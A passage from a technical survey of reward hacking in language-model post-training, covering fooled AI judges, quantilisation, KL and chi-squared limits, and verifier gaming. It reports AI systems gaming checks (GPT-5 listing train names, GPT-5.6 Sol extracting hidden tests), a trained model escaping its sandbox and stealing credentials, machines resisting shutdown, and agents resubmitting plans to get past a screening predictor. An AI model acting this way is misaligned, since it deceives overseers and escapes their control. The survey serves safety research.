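where $a$ is the policy's accuracy, $t$ the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers and $f$ the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Before training, these were 0.21, 0.96 and 0.65. In the run that Zhou analysed most closely, $f$ rose to 0.91 while $t$ hardly changed, so the judge could barely tell correct answers from wrong ones. The wrong answers that it accepted had become shorter and tidier but still contained mistakes in arithmetic.

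The damage depends on how often the model is wrong. When the models reasoned step by step, their starting accuracy was between 76% and 88%, and the share of answers the judge accepted exceeded accuracy by only 9 to 13 points. The judge was still unreliable on the remaining errors, accepting 54% of them in one such run.

Adding judges from other model families helped less than one might hope. Zhou had Llama and Gemma judges rescore the answers, and both accepted more of the wrong ones after training than before. The share of wrong answers that all three families accepted rose from 44% to 55%. If the three judges had erred independently at their individual rates, the shares would have been about 24% and 47%. The judges therefore tended to accept the same wrong answers even before training, and training made wrong answers more convincing to each of them. In Wang's results, wrong answers that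 fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled a Llama judge, but those that fooled the larger Qwen judges fooled it to some extent.

The most effective remedy in Zhou's tests was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it had to grade. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when the prompt only told it to recompute the solution. When the answer-first method provided the training reward, the policy did not learn to exploit the judge.

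A judge of this kind accepts a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it fails to solve those problems itself. In Zhou's experiment this limit was 7%, apparently because the judge could reason and the writer could not. The limit doesn't protect a model with a fixed false belief, which would commit to the same wrong answer every time. The method also requires an answer that the judge can match exactly, so it doesn't work for essays or advice.

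## Limiting how far a model can push on a proxy

Better judges and rubrics make a proxy more accurate, but developers can't expect to find all of its errors. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a simple version of this. If a model can fail in $K$ ways, developers need on the order of $K \log K$ labelled samples to see them all, even if every sample shows a failure. With 1,000 equally common kinds of failure, developers would need about 7,500 samples on average to see them all, and after 5,000 they would still be missing about seven.

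The alternative is to accept a flawed proxy and limit how far the policy can move from behaviour that people already trust. RLHF's KL penalty does this, but other limits offer stronger guarantees.

### Quantilisation

Quantilisation replaces the search for the best action with a random choice among good ones. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper. A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by the proxy and samples from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 1$, it imitates the trusted distribution. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser limited to actions in that distribution.

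Let $D(a)$ be the trusted probability of action $a$ and $Q(a)$ the quantiliser's. The actions in the top fraction have a total probability of $q$, so rescaling them to sum to one multiplies each by $1/q$. All other actions drop to zero. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows that $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$ also holds for an action on the boundary. If $c(a)$ is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

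$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{D}[c]}{q}$$

This limit holds however wrong the proxy is, because the argument for it does not use the proxy. With $q = 0.01$, expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution. If trusted behaviour causes a serious accident once in a million decisions, the quantiliser causes one at most once in 10,000. But if trusted behaviour causes an accident once in 100 decisions, the limit is 100%, so it is useless.

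Gans's example with three responses shows both cases. Here the reference model is the trusted distribution and an unacceptable response is the harm.

| $q$ | Probability of C | Average reward | Average quality | Limit on unacceptable responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.621 | 0.880 | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.624 | 0.800 | none |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.640 | 0.400 | none |

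With $q = 0.5$, quality is higher than RLHF achieves at any $\beta$ in this example (about 0.86). But a quarter of the reference model's responses are already unacceptable, so the guarantee soon becomes meaningless. The guarantee is useful against harms that are serious and rare.

Limiting harm in this way reduces performance. If proxy scores are normally distributed, the quantiliser's average score is 1.8 standard deviations above the trusted average with $q = 0.1$, 2.7 with $q = 0.01$ and 3.4 with $q = 0.001$. Each tenfold increase in the permitted harm improves the score by less than the one before. A quantiliser will also rarely take an excellent action if the trusted distribution rarely produces it.

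According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the idea, Taylor showed that quantilisation is optimal among strategies with the same limit on harm. It is optimal because it gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the limit allows. Raising any action's probability further would break the limit if that action carried all the harm.

Developers already use two sampling methods that limit harm in a similar way. Best-of-n sampling has density $n u^{n-1}$, which never exceeds $n$, so it makes no response more than $n$ times as likely. Best-of-100 therefore has the same limit on harm as a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$, with a slightly lower average score (2.5 standard deviations). Rejection sampling is a quantiliser whose $q$ is the share of responses that pass. In the earlier programming example, a quarter of responses passed the tests, so the rate of cheating could rise at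 most fourfold, and it did, from 5% to 20%.

### When the limit on harm fails

The limit applies to one decision at a time. Suppose an accident requires three odd choices in a row, and people make each of them 1% of the time, independently, so their accident rate is one in a million. A quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ that treats each choice separately could make all three every time. Ranking whole sequences of choices limits the rate to one in 10,000. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends quantilisation to multi-step problems and gives an efficient algorithm for computing the policy. For language models, ranking whole sequences means selecting whole responses instead of individual tokens.

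The proof also assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only make an action worse. Suppose instead that half of people's actions have an unmeasured benefit of 1,000 and half have an unmeasured loss of 1,000. These effects average to zero, but a quantiliser with $q = 0.5$ might draw all its actions from the half with the loss. Carey proves that if the unmeasured part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation has any guarantee. If it can be arbitrarily good but only slightly bad, either imitation or plain maximisation has the best guarantee.

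Carey also tested quantilisation on three simulated control tasks, by training imitators on the demonstrations that scored highest on a deliberately flawed proxy. In a walking task, for example, the proxy was how far the simulated body leaned forward, and reinforcement learning produced a policy that leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers outperformed reinforcement learning on the true goal in all three tasks. However, only the quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ in the walking task was substantially better than plain imitation, and quantilisers were somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. One of those two was pinball, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee. The top 1% of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games, so a shortage of data may partly explain the result.

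Random choice can also help when an agent observes false rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses an agent that chooses at random among states that appear to have a high reward. If 1,000 states appear to give a reward of at least 0.9 and 50 of those readings are false, the agent earns at least 0.855 on average by spending equal time in each state. A maximiser might settle in one of the 50 and earn nothing. According to the paper, the guarantee is weak when an agent can spend only a small part of its time in high-reward states.

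### How much a KL limit allows

A quantiliser limits the largest ratio between its probabilities and the trusted ones. The KL divergence is an average of log-ratios, so a policy can stay within a KL limit while making a rare action vastly more likely. The $\chi^2$ divergence is stricter, because it averages the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, D) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{D(a)} - 1\right]$$

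Suppose trusted behaviour causes a disaster once in a million decisions and the proxy rewards the disaster. For each measure of distance from trusted behaviour, the table shows how often a policy could cause the disaster while staying as close as a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to the same set of outcomes.

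| What the limit applies to | Value of the limit | Highest chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio of probabilities | 100 | 0.01% |
| $\chi^2$ divergence | 99 | 1% |
| KL divergence | 4.6 nats | 38% |
| Total variation distance | 0.99 | 99% |

Any finite limit on KL divergence from the trusted policy rules out a disaster that the trusted policy never causes, because a policy that sometimes causes it has infinite KL divergence from the trusted one.

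This property holds only if the reference model is the trusted policy itself. In RLHF, the reference model is only trained to imitate people. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows with a short example that a policy can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the people it imitates. Suppose people never take a certain action, while the imitator and the policy both take it 1% of the time. The policy matches the imitator exactly, so its divergence from the imitator is zero. The divergence from the people to the imitator, which SFT minimises, is only 0.01 nats, but the divergence from the policy to the people is infinite.

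SFT punishes such additions only lightly, and reinforcement learning can then make them common.

### Why more demonstrations help slowly

Cohen and colleagues prove that a KL limit can fail in this way in new situations even if the imitator is ideal. Their imitator treats every computer program as a possible explanation of people's behaviour, gives shorter programs more weight, and updates the weights as it gets more data.

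Take any program that predicts people well, and an event $E$ that has never happened. A slightly longer program makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then pursues the proxy. The data can't distinguish between the two programs, because they have agreed so far. If the change adds $\Delta$ bits, the longer program keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. The same is true for every program, so once $E$ happens, the imitator gives the proxy-seeking behaviour a total weight of at least $2^{-\Delta}$. A policy $\pi$ that adopts this behaviour therefore satisfies

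$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{imitator}) \le \Delta \log 2, \qquad \Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v) + d$$

Here $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something, $U$ is the proxy, $v$ stands for the target score (which the paper multiplies by the imitator's probability of the history so far) and $d$ is a constant. The target can be as close to the maximum as one likes. (The paper divides by $\log 2$ instead of multiplying, which gives a looser but still valid limit.)

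If $\Delta$ were 20 bits, the switch would add at most 14 nats of KL divergence in total, however long the policy kept pursuing the proxy. The policy can also imitate people until a suitable event occurs, which adds almost no divergence. Real code for planning would need far more than 20 bits. Cohen and colleagues call $d$ small but give no figure, so we can't use the theorem to set a safe limit for an actual model.

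The formula does not include the amount of training data, which matters only because the simplest new event needs a longer description once more events have already happened. Some simple events always remain, such as reaching step $10^{100}$, which is easy to describe and far beyond any dataset. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Developers could therefore relax the KL limit only very slowly as they collected more demonstrations.

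No computer can run this ideal imitator, and a neural network might rule out behaviour to which the ideal imitator would still assign some probability. The theorem identifies a risk of careful imitation in general, and experiments are needed to test how relevant it is to language models.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in a conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that had only been pretrained, was the reference model and also wrote the student's lines. The reward was a small classifier's rating of how positive the student's replies were. They built the policy so that its total KL divergence from the reference model could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation, instead of using a penalty.

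With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to stay silent. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, so the teacher could reliably earn reward when neither side said anything. The teacher used most of its budget in its first few turns. After that, staying silent used very little, because Mixtral assigned high probability to the established pattern continuing. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only some of the time.

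GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred the reference model's conversations to those of the 10-nat policies in 85% of comparisons, and to those of the 20-nat policies in 89%. Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the total KL budget left silence about as common with 10 nats and made it more common with 20. A policy's behaviour can therefore change completely even when the KL divergence per token is small.

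If a policy always does something that the reference model does in fewer than one in 22,000 conversations, its KL divergence from the reference model exceeds 10 nats. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so they conclude that their policy was further from people than from Mixtral. This is an educated guess, because they did not check the training data and the 10-nat policies were silent only part of the time.

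The experiment shows that a modest KL budget is enough to move an imitator into a simple pattern that people rarely follow. It did not involve an unprecedented event or a dangerous strategy, and it did not test the theorem's assumption that near-maximal reward generally comes from simple behaviour. It covered one task and six policies, after the researchers discarded a seventh that had earned little reward.

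### An imitator that asks for help

Simulators have a similar weakness. In *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026) point out that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step that a policy can learn to revisit. They leave the policy unrestricted and train the simulator against policies chosen to expose its largest errors. In control tasks, this reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The equivalent for an imitator would be to consult the demonstrator where the policy is likely to exploit a mistake.

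Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that does consult the demonstrator, based on earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives. Suppose there are two plausible models and three actions:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
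| Model B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | |
| Cautious imitator | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.3 |

The lowest probabilities sum to 0.7, and the imitator asks a person what to do the other 30% of the time. If the set contains the correct model, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator. A policy within 10 nats of this imitator is then within 10 nats of the demonstrator, and it can't do anything the demonstrator never does. PEPO, the ensemble version of DPO, rescales its lowest probabilities instead of asking a person, so it doesn't have this guarantee.

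The imitator needs a human to answer its questions. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking at each step is finite, even over infinite time. This still allows many questions. For example, an imitator that asked with probability $t^{-0.4}$ at step $t$ would satisfy the condition, but it would ask about 6,600 questions in the first million steps and still be asking about once every 250 steps at the end.

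The set of plausible models also has to be large enough to include the correct one with high probability. A program describing a person would be enormous and start with a tiny weight, so the imitator would presumably have to consider a huge number of models and ask about almost everything at first. Nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might be a step in the right direction, but they are reluctant to endorse one where mistakes could be catastrophic. They also acknowledge that keeping a policy close to human behaviour could limit how far it surpasses people.

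### A guarantee on true reward

*Correlated Proxies*, the source of the definition of hackability used earlier, limits the policy with the $\chi^2$ divergence instead. *Correlated Proxies* assumes that the proxy has a correlation of $r$ with true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. For any policy that does nothing the base policy never does, it proves that

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

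Both gains are improvements over the base policy, in standard deviations of the respective reward under the base policy.

The proof splits the proxy into $r$ times the true reward plus a remainder, with both rewards measured in standard deviations. Under the base policy, the remainder averages zero and has variance $1 - r^2$. When the policy changes, the remainder's average can rise by at most the square root in the formula. Any further gain in the proxy must come from an increase in the true reward.

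In Gans's example, $r$ is 0.88. For the quantiliser with $q = 0.5$, $\chi^2$ is 0.96 and the theorem guarantees an average quality of at least 0.83; the actual average is 0.88. For a policy that always gives response C, $\chi^2$ is 49. The proxy rises by 1.3 standard deviations, but the remainder could account for up to 3.3, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

This suggests training the policy on its proxy reward minus a multiple of $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with a smaller multiple when the correlation is higher. Developers would have to estimate the correlation from trustworthy ratings of the base policy's behaviour. The method can also be too cautious. *Correlated Proxies* constructs cases in which a policy could increase both the proxy and the true reward, but no policy is guaranteed a gain.

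The theorem uses the $\chi^2$ divergence between occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. RLHF's penalty compares only the policies' choices in a given state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time made choices close to the base policy's, but the patient's blood sugar gradually moved far outside the healthy range. A limit on the divergence between occupancy measures would catch this. The two approaches are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response to a prompt, but they can differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

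The table gives the true reward (higher is better) in two of the five test environments. In the RLHF test, a large reward model provided the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy.

| Training | Diabetes treatment (thousands) | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy without a penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on choices | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on choices | −74.8 | 16.94 |
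| KL penalty on state-action occupancy | −48.9 | equivalent |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on state-action occupancy | −47.6 | equivalent |

In the diabetes test, switching the penalty from choices to occupancy made a much larger difference than switching from KL to $\chi^2$. In the RLHF test, $\chi^2$ scored only 0.13 higher than KL, which is within the variation between KL runs, so the result is weak evidence that $\chi^2$ is better for chatbots. The researchers chose each penalty's strength using the true reward, which a developer usually can't measure. Estimating occupancy also requires training another network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and that network can make mistakes.

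### What each guarantee requires

| Limit | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilisation | Trusted behaviour rarely does harm, and the proxy omits only harms | Expected harm at most $1/q$ times the trusted level |
| KL limit around the trusted policy | The trusted policy itself is available | The policy never does what the trusted policy never does |
| KL limit around the cautious imitator | The imitator's set includes the correct model, and people answer its questions | With high probability, the policy is as close to the demonstrator as to the imitator |
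| $\chi^2$ limit on occupancy | The correlation between proxy and true reward is known | A minimum average true reward |

A quantiliser that samples from an imitator has the problem that Cohen and colleagues describe. If people never take a certain action but the imitator takes it 1% of the time, a quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ may take it every time. Developers can avoid this by treating the imitator itself as the baseline and measuring how often it does harm. But 10,000 samples without an accident show only that the imitator's accident rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, so with $q = 0.01$ the limit on the quantiliser's rate is still 3%. The $\chi^2$ guarantee also uses a baseline that developers can measure, but it concerns average reward, so a policy can satisfy it and still cause a rare disaster.

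DPO has the weakest protection in practice, because with a fixed dataset its $\beta$ doesn't control the probability of unlabelled responses. χPO adds a second divergence, $\chi^2$.

Plain SFT doesn't optimize a score, so it creates no pressure to amplify an imitator's rare mistakes. Training on the best of $n$ responses can multiply a mistake's probability by up to $n$ in each round, if the model copies the distribution of selected responses exactly. On-policy distillation uses the reverse KL, which is the right direction for safety, but it protects against harm only as well as the teacher does.

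AI feedback does not itself limit how far a model can push on a proxy, so any limit must come from the training method that uses the judge's verdicts. With reinforcement learning, the limit is usually a KL penalty. Some developers leave the penalty out, and when it is weak, even a small bias in the judge can outweigh it, as in the earlier example of the confident tone.

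## Whether any training method can do without a proxy

A KL limit or a quantiliser reduces the harm that a flawed proxy can do, but the proxy is still there. A common objection to the alternatives to RLHF is that they all optimise against a proxy too. That objection can mean two things:

- The weak claim is that developers always compute the training loss from something other than the goal itself.
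- The strong claim is that training also searches for outputs that exploit the difference.

RLHF, DPO, imitation, distillation and AI feedback all rely on a proxy for the quality of an answer, because no program can measure that quality directly. The counterexamples by Joshi and colleagues show that even flawless demonstrations are only a proxy.

Games are the clearest exceptions. The rules of chess define winning, so a program that detects checkmate measures the goal itself. Formal mathematics comes close, because a proof checker accepts only valid proofs. But someone still has to translate the problem into formal language, and a model may prove a mistranslated statement that is easier than the original.

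The strong claim requires more. Outputs have to compete on the proxy, and training has to make the winners more common.

| Method | Proxy | Does training search for the proxy's errors? |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback | A score | Yes, among the policy's own responses |
| Best-of-n fine-tuning, rejection sampling | A score or a test | Yes, among the samples in each round |
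| Online DPO | Labels on fresh responses | Yes |
| On-policy distillation | The teacher's probabilities | Partly, because the reward is highest only when the student matches the teacher |
| DPO on a fixed dataset | Existing comparisons | No, because nothing scores new responses |
| SFT on unselected demonstrations | Likelihood of the demonstrations | No |

When a model is trained with DPO on a fixed dataset, the quality of its answers can rise and fall much as it does in RLHF. But no training step favours a new response because it fools a scorer, so the model has no direct way to discover a trick such as impersonating the judge.

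Selection can also happen after training. A developer who trains 20 models by SFT and releases the one with the best benchmark score is searching, though weakly. On average, this can make a flaw at most 20 times as common as releasing one of the models at random would.

### When raising a proxy can never do harm

Skalse and colleagues asked when a higher proxy reward can never mean a lower true reward. They consider an environment with finitely many states and actions, in which there are at least two actions and an agent can reach every state. The value of a policy under a reward $R$ is

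$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

where $F^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. Two rewards are hackable on a set of policies $\Pi$ if $\Pi$ contains two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

A reward is trivial on $\Pi$ if every policy in $\Pi$ has the same value, and two rewards are equivalent on $\Pi$ if they rank its policies in the same order. The main theorem is that if $\Pi$ contains an open set, any two rewards that are non-trivial and unhackable on $\Pi$ are equivalent on $\Pi$. Roughly, $\Pi$ contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's.

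The set of all policies meets this condition. So do the set of policies whose reward is within any fixed positive distance of the best possible and the set of nearly deterministic policies. The result therefore still applies if we look only at good policies.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with true rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0, and the proxy gives them 1, 0.45 and 0. The proxy ranks the responses correctly. But a policy that always gives the second response has an average proxy reward of 0.45 and an average true reward of 0.6, while a policy that gives the first and third responses with equal probability averages 0.5 on both. Switching from the always-second policy to the mixed one therefore raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

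For a model that gives one response to each prompt, a non-trivial proxy avoids such reversals over all policies only if it equals the true reward times a positive constant, plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. A reward model fitted to a finite set of labels will almost never satisfy this condition.

Restricting the set of policies can make a proxy safer. Skalse and colleagues also prove that for any reward and any finite set of policies, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to that reward. Their statement required only that at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on one line. Along a line, a reward can only steadily rise, steadily fall or stay constant, so two non-trivial rewards rank the policies either in the same order or in opposite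 orders.

The proxy in the example is safe if the only policies are the three that each give one response every time. With two prompts of the same kind, it is unsafe even without randomness, because a policy can give the first response to one prompt and the third to the other. The theorem for finite sets guarantees that some safe proxy exists, but a developer may not have found it. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans three equally important rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, but one that counts only the attic is unsafe because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms.

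This applies to RLHF because, if the reference model gives every response some probability, the policies within a given KL divergence of it contain an open set. Limiting KL divergence therefore can't make an imperfect proxy unhackable, although it can limit how much true reward the policy loses.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to a real language model. Such a model has far fewer parameters than there are prompts and responses, so the policies it can represent probably contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues give examples of infinite policy sets that contain no open set, and some of these allow a safe proxy while others don't.

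They also call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts reversals of any size, including those between policies that training would never reach. They stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. Under the more lenient definition in *Correlated Proxies*, the proxy in the example isn't hackable, because the policy that maximises it always gives the first response, which is also truly the best. The theorem shows that developers can't expect a general guarantee, but experiments are needed to find out how often optimisation does damage.

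### Exact checks that accept the wrong thing

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses a program to score each response, for example by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running code against tests. It is the most promising candidate for a method that needs no proxy, because it has no learned scorer to exploit. In the experiments on AI judges, policies trained on exact answers usually became more accurate, while many of those trained on a judge's verdicts became less accurate.

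But an output can still pass the check without doing the task. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites checkers that rewarded correct final answers reached by invalid reasoning, and test suites that accepted programs able to pass only the visible tests. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that a checker may also accept a program's printed output as proof that the program works. Its remedy is to test the checker on many unusual inputs before training starts.

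In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) studied a check that made no mistakes about what it tested. Models read descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and had to find the rule that separated them, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A program checked whether the proposed rule gave every train the right direction. GPT-5 and other models trained with RLVR sometimes listed the eastbound trains by name instead, which passed the check without stating any rule. GPT-5 also disguised such lists as rules.

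Helff and colleagues detected this shortcut by renaming the trains and applying the same answer again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. GPT-5-mini used the shortcut 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium effort and 84 times at high effort. All models combined used it 40 times in the ten easiest difficulty levels and 458 times in the ten hardest. The GPT-4 and Ministral models never used it.

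Those models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so the comparison alone doesn't identify the cause. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of one model with different checks. The copy trained on the original check increasingly learned to pass it without finding a rule, while the copy trained on the check with renamed trains did not. This is good evidence that the check caused the behaviour, though it covers only one kind of puzzle. It also supports the best reply from defenders of RLVR, that developers can fix a gap in a check once they know about it.

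A checker's mistakes seem to do more damage when it is too generous than when it is too strict. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested models with 4 billion parameters on one narrow kind of task and found that damage rose 2.3 times as steeply with error for overly generous checkers as for overly strict ones. A likely reason is that training reinforces wrongly accepted responses, while wrongly rejecting a response only withholds a reward.

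### Reward hacking in production training

Closing gaps one at a time is harder at the scale of a leading developer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its model Mythos Preview in February 2026. The model had begun to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks with no mention of a reviewer. It also added excessive caveats to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. That reward was almost certainly not an exact check, so the episode is evidence about automated rewards in general.

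By spring, Anthropic was producing training environments (tasks combined with the means of grading them) faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems ranging from reward hacking to broken tasks. Some flawed environments stayed in training too long because human reviewers dismissed warnings about them as false alarms.

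Anthropic then trained a model of the same class as its Opus models on 80 environments it knew to be hackable. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) report in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* that this model learned more than particular exploits. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it broke out of its sandbox (an isolated computing environment), stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The model it started from never made such attacks. In tests without a clear grader or a harmful way to earn reward, the trained model appeared aligned.

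The experiment is a deliberate worst case, since Anthropic chose the environments for their flaws, and another language model simulated the results of the attacks. Anthropic reports that its released models misbehaved less in the same simulations.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), an Anthropic study, found that models that learned to hack real training environments became misaligned in other ways. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, using four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. They described three ways to cheat on programming tests and told the models not to use them. All four models still learned to cheat under most KL penalty strengths.

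The wider misalignment was much less consistent. Among runs that learned to cheat from synthetic documents instead of the prompt, overall misalignment rates were 6% to 13%, and much of this came from one test in which the model could frame a colleague. The evidence that RLVR can teach models to cheat is therefore stronger than the evidence that cheating makes them broadly misaligned.

Cheating can also distort measurements of what a model can do. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that the model completes half the time. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to find out about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

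| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It measured how the model behaved, not why, so the result doesn't show that training on checkable rewards taught the model to cheat. The result does show that estimates based on passing the checks can differ more than twentyfold from estimates based on doing the tasks. METR adds that prompts and task wording can also affect how often a model cheats.

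### Keeping the reward uncertain

Another approach accepts that the stated reward is wrong and trains an agent to treat it as evidence. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues assume that designers write a reward $\tilde r$ that works reasonably well in the environments they have in mind. The agent then estimates the true reward $r$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(r \mid \tilde r) \propto P(r)\,P(\tilde r \mid r), \qquad P(\tilde r \mid r) \propto \exp\big(\kappa\,J_r(\pi_{\tilde r})\big)$$

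Here $\pi_{\tilde r}$ is the behaviour that the stated reward produces in the designers' environment, and $\kappa$ represents how reliably designers choose a reward that works there. In the paper's example, a robot's designers think only of grass and dirt, but the robot later encounters lava. The stated reward contains no information about lava, so the robot remains uncertain whether lava is good or bad, and a cautious planner avoids it.

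Assistance games extend this idea to ongoing interaction. A person and a machine share a reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to learn it from what the person does. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues for this approach in *Human Compatible* (2019), partly because a machine that is uncertain about the reward has a reason to accept correction.

A simplified version of the *Off-Switch Game* by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) shows why. Suppose a machine assigns probability $p$ to a planned action being worth $+1$ to a person, and otherwise the action is worth $-1$. If the machine goes ahead, its expected gain is $2p - 1$. If it first asks the person, who gives the wrong verdict with probability $e$, and acts only if they approve, its expected gain is $p - e$. It should therefore ask whenever $e < 1 - p$. At $p = 0.6$, it should ask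 even a person who is wrong 30% of the time, but at $p = 0.99$, it should ask only if the person is wrong less than 1% of the time.

The proxy now consists of the machine's prior and its model of the person. Suppose the machine assigns a 90% probability to a user wanting correct answers and 10% to her wanting answers that merely sound confident. It also assumes that users judge answers by what they want with 95% accuracy. This user in fact wants correct answers but can't spot the mistakes in confident ones. After she approves two confident wrong answers, the machine assigns a 98% probability to her wanting confidence. Its remaining 2% doubt is smaller than the 5% error rate it assumes for her, so it would no longer check with her before giving another such answer. If its model had accounted for her inability to spot the mistakes, her approval would not have changed the original 90%.

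Carey made this objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), showing that a machine may not let people shut it down if its model of them is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann proved more generally in 2018 that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from the mistakes they make, even with a preference for simple explanations, so some assumption about human error has to come from outside the data.

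Uncertainty about the reward also helps only if the agent can learn more or is cautious. An agent that has stopped learning and maximises its expected reward is maximising the average of the candidate rewards, which is itself a proxy. Defenders can reply that a machine that allows for error in its model of people is still safer than one that assumes its score is correct. That seems right, but so far researchers have tested these ideas mostly in small simulated worlds.

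### Prediction without a goal

Pure prediction avoids the search in a different way. During pretraining, a model predicts text that already exists, so it can't lower its loss by changing that text. The weak claim still holds, because a model that accurately predicts human text repeats human misconceptions.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building safe AI on prediction. Its "Scientist AI" would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories that fit the data, and another would use them to answer questions and say how uncertain the answers are. The system would have no goals of its own, and developers could use it to block dangerous actions by other AI systems.

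The advantage lasts only as long as nothing selects the predictor's outputs by their effects. Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of failing, but a published forecast of failure would cause a panic and raise the chance to 99%. Without a panic, the best forecast is 30%, which has an average log loss of 0.61 nats. A forecast of 99% causes the panic that makes it accurate, and its average loss is 0.06 nats. A developer who tests several predictors in public and keeps the most accurate one will therefore favour a predictor that causes the panic. In *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rorke suggest removing this incentive by scoring a predictor only on answers that nobody saw.

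When a predictor screens an agent's plans, the agent may get a harmful plan approved by submitting many versions of it. If the predictor wrongly approves 1% of harmful plans and its errors are independent, an agent that submits 100 versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Stopping the agent after its first rejection would keep that chance at 1%. But if developers train the agent with the predictor's approval as a reward, training rewards the harmful plans that the predictor wrongly approves, and the agent can learn to produce them.

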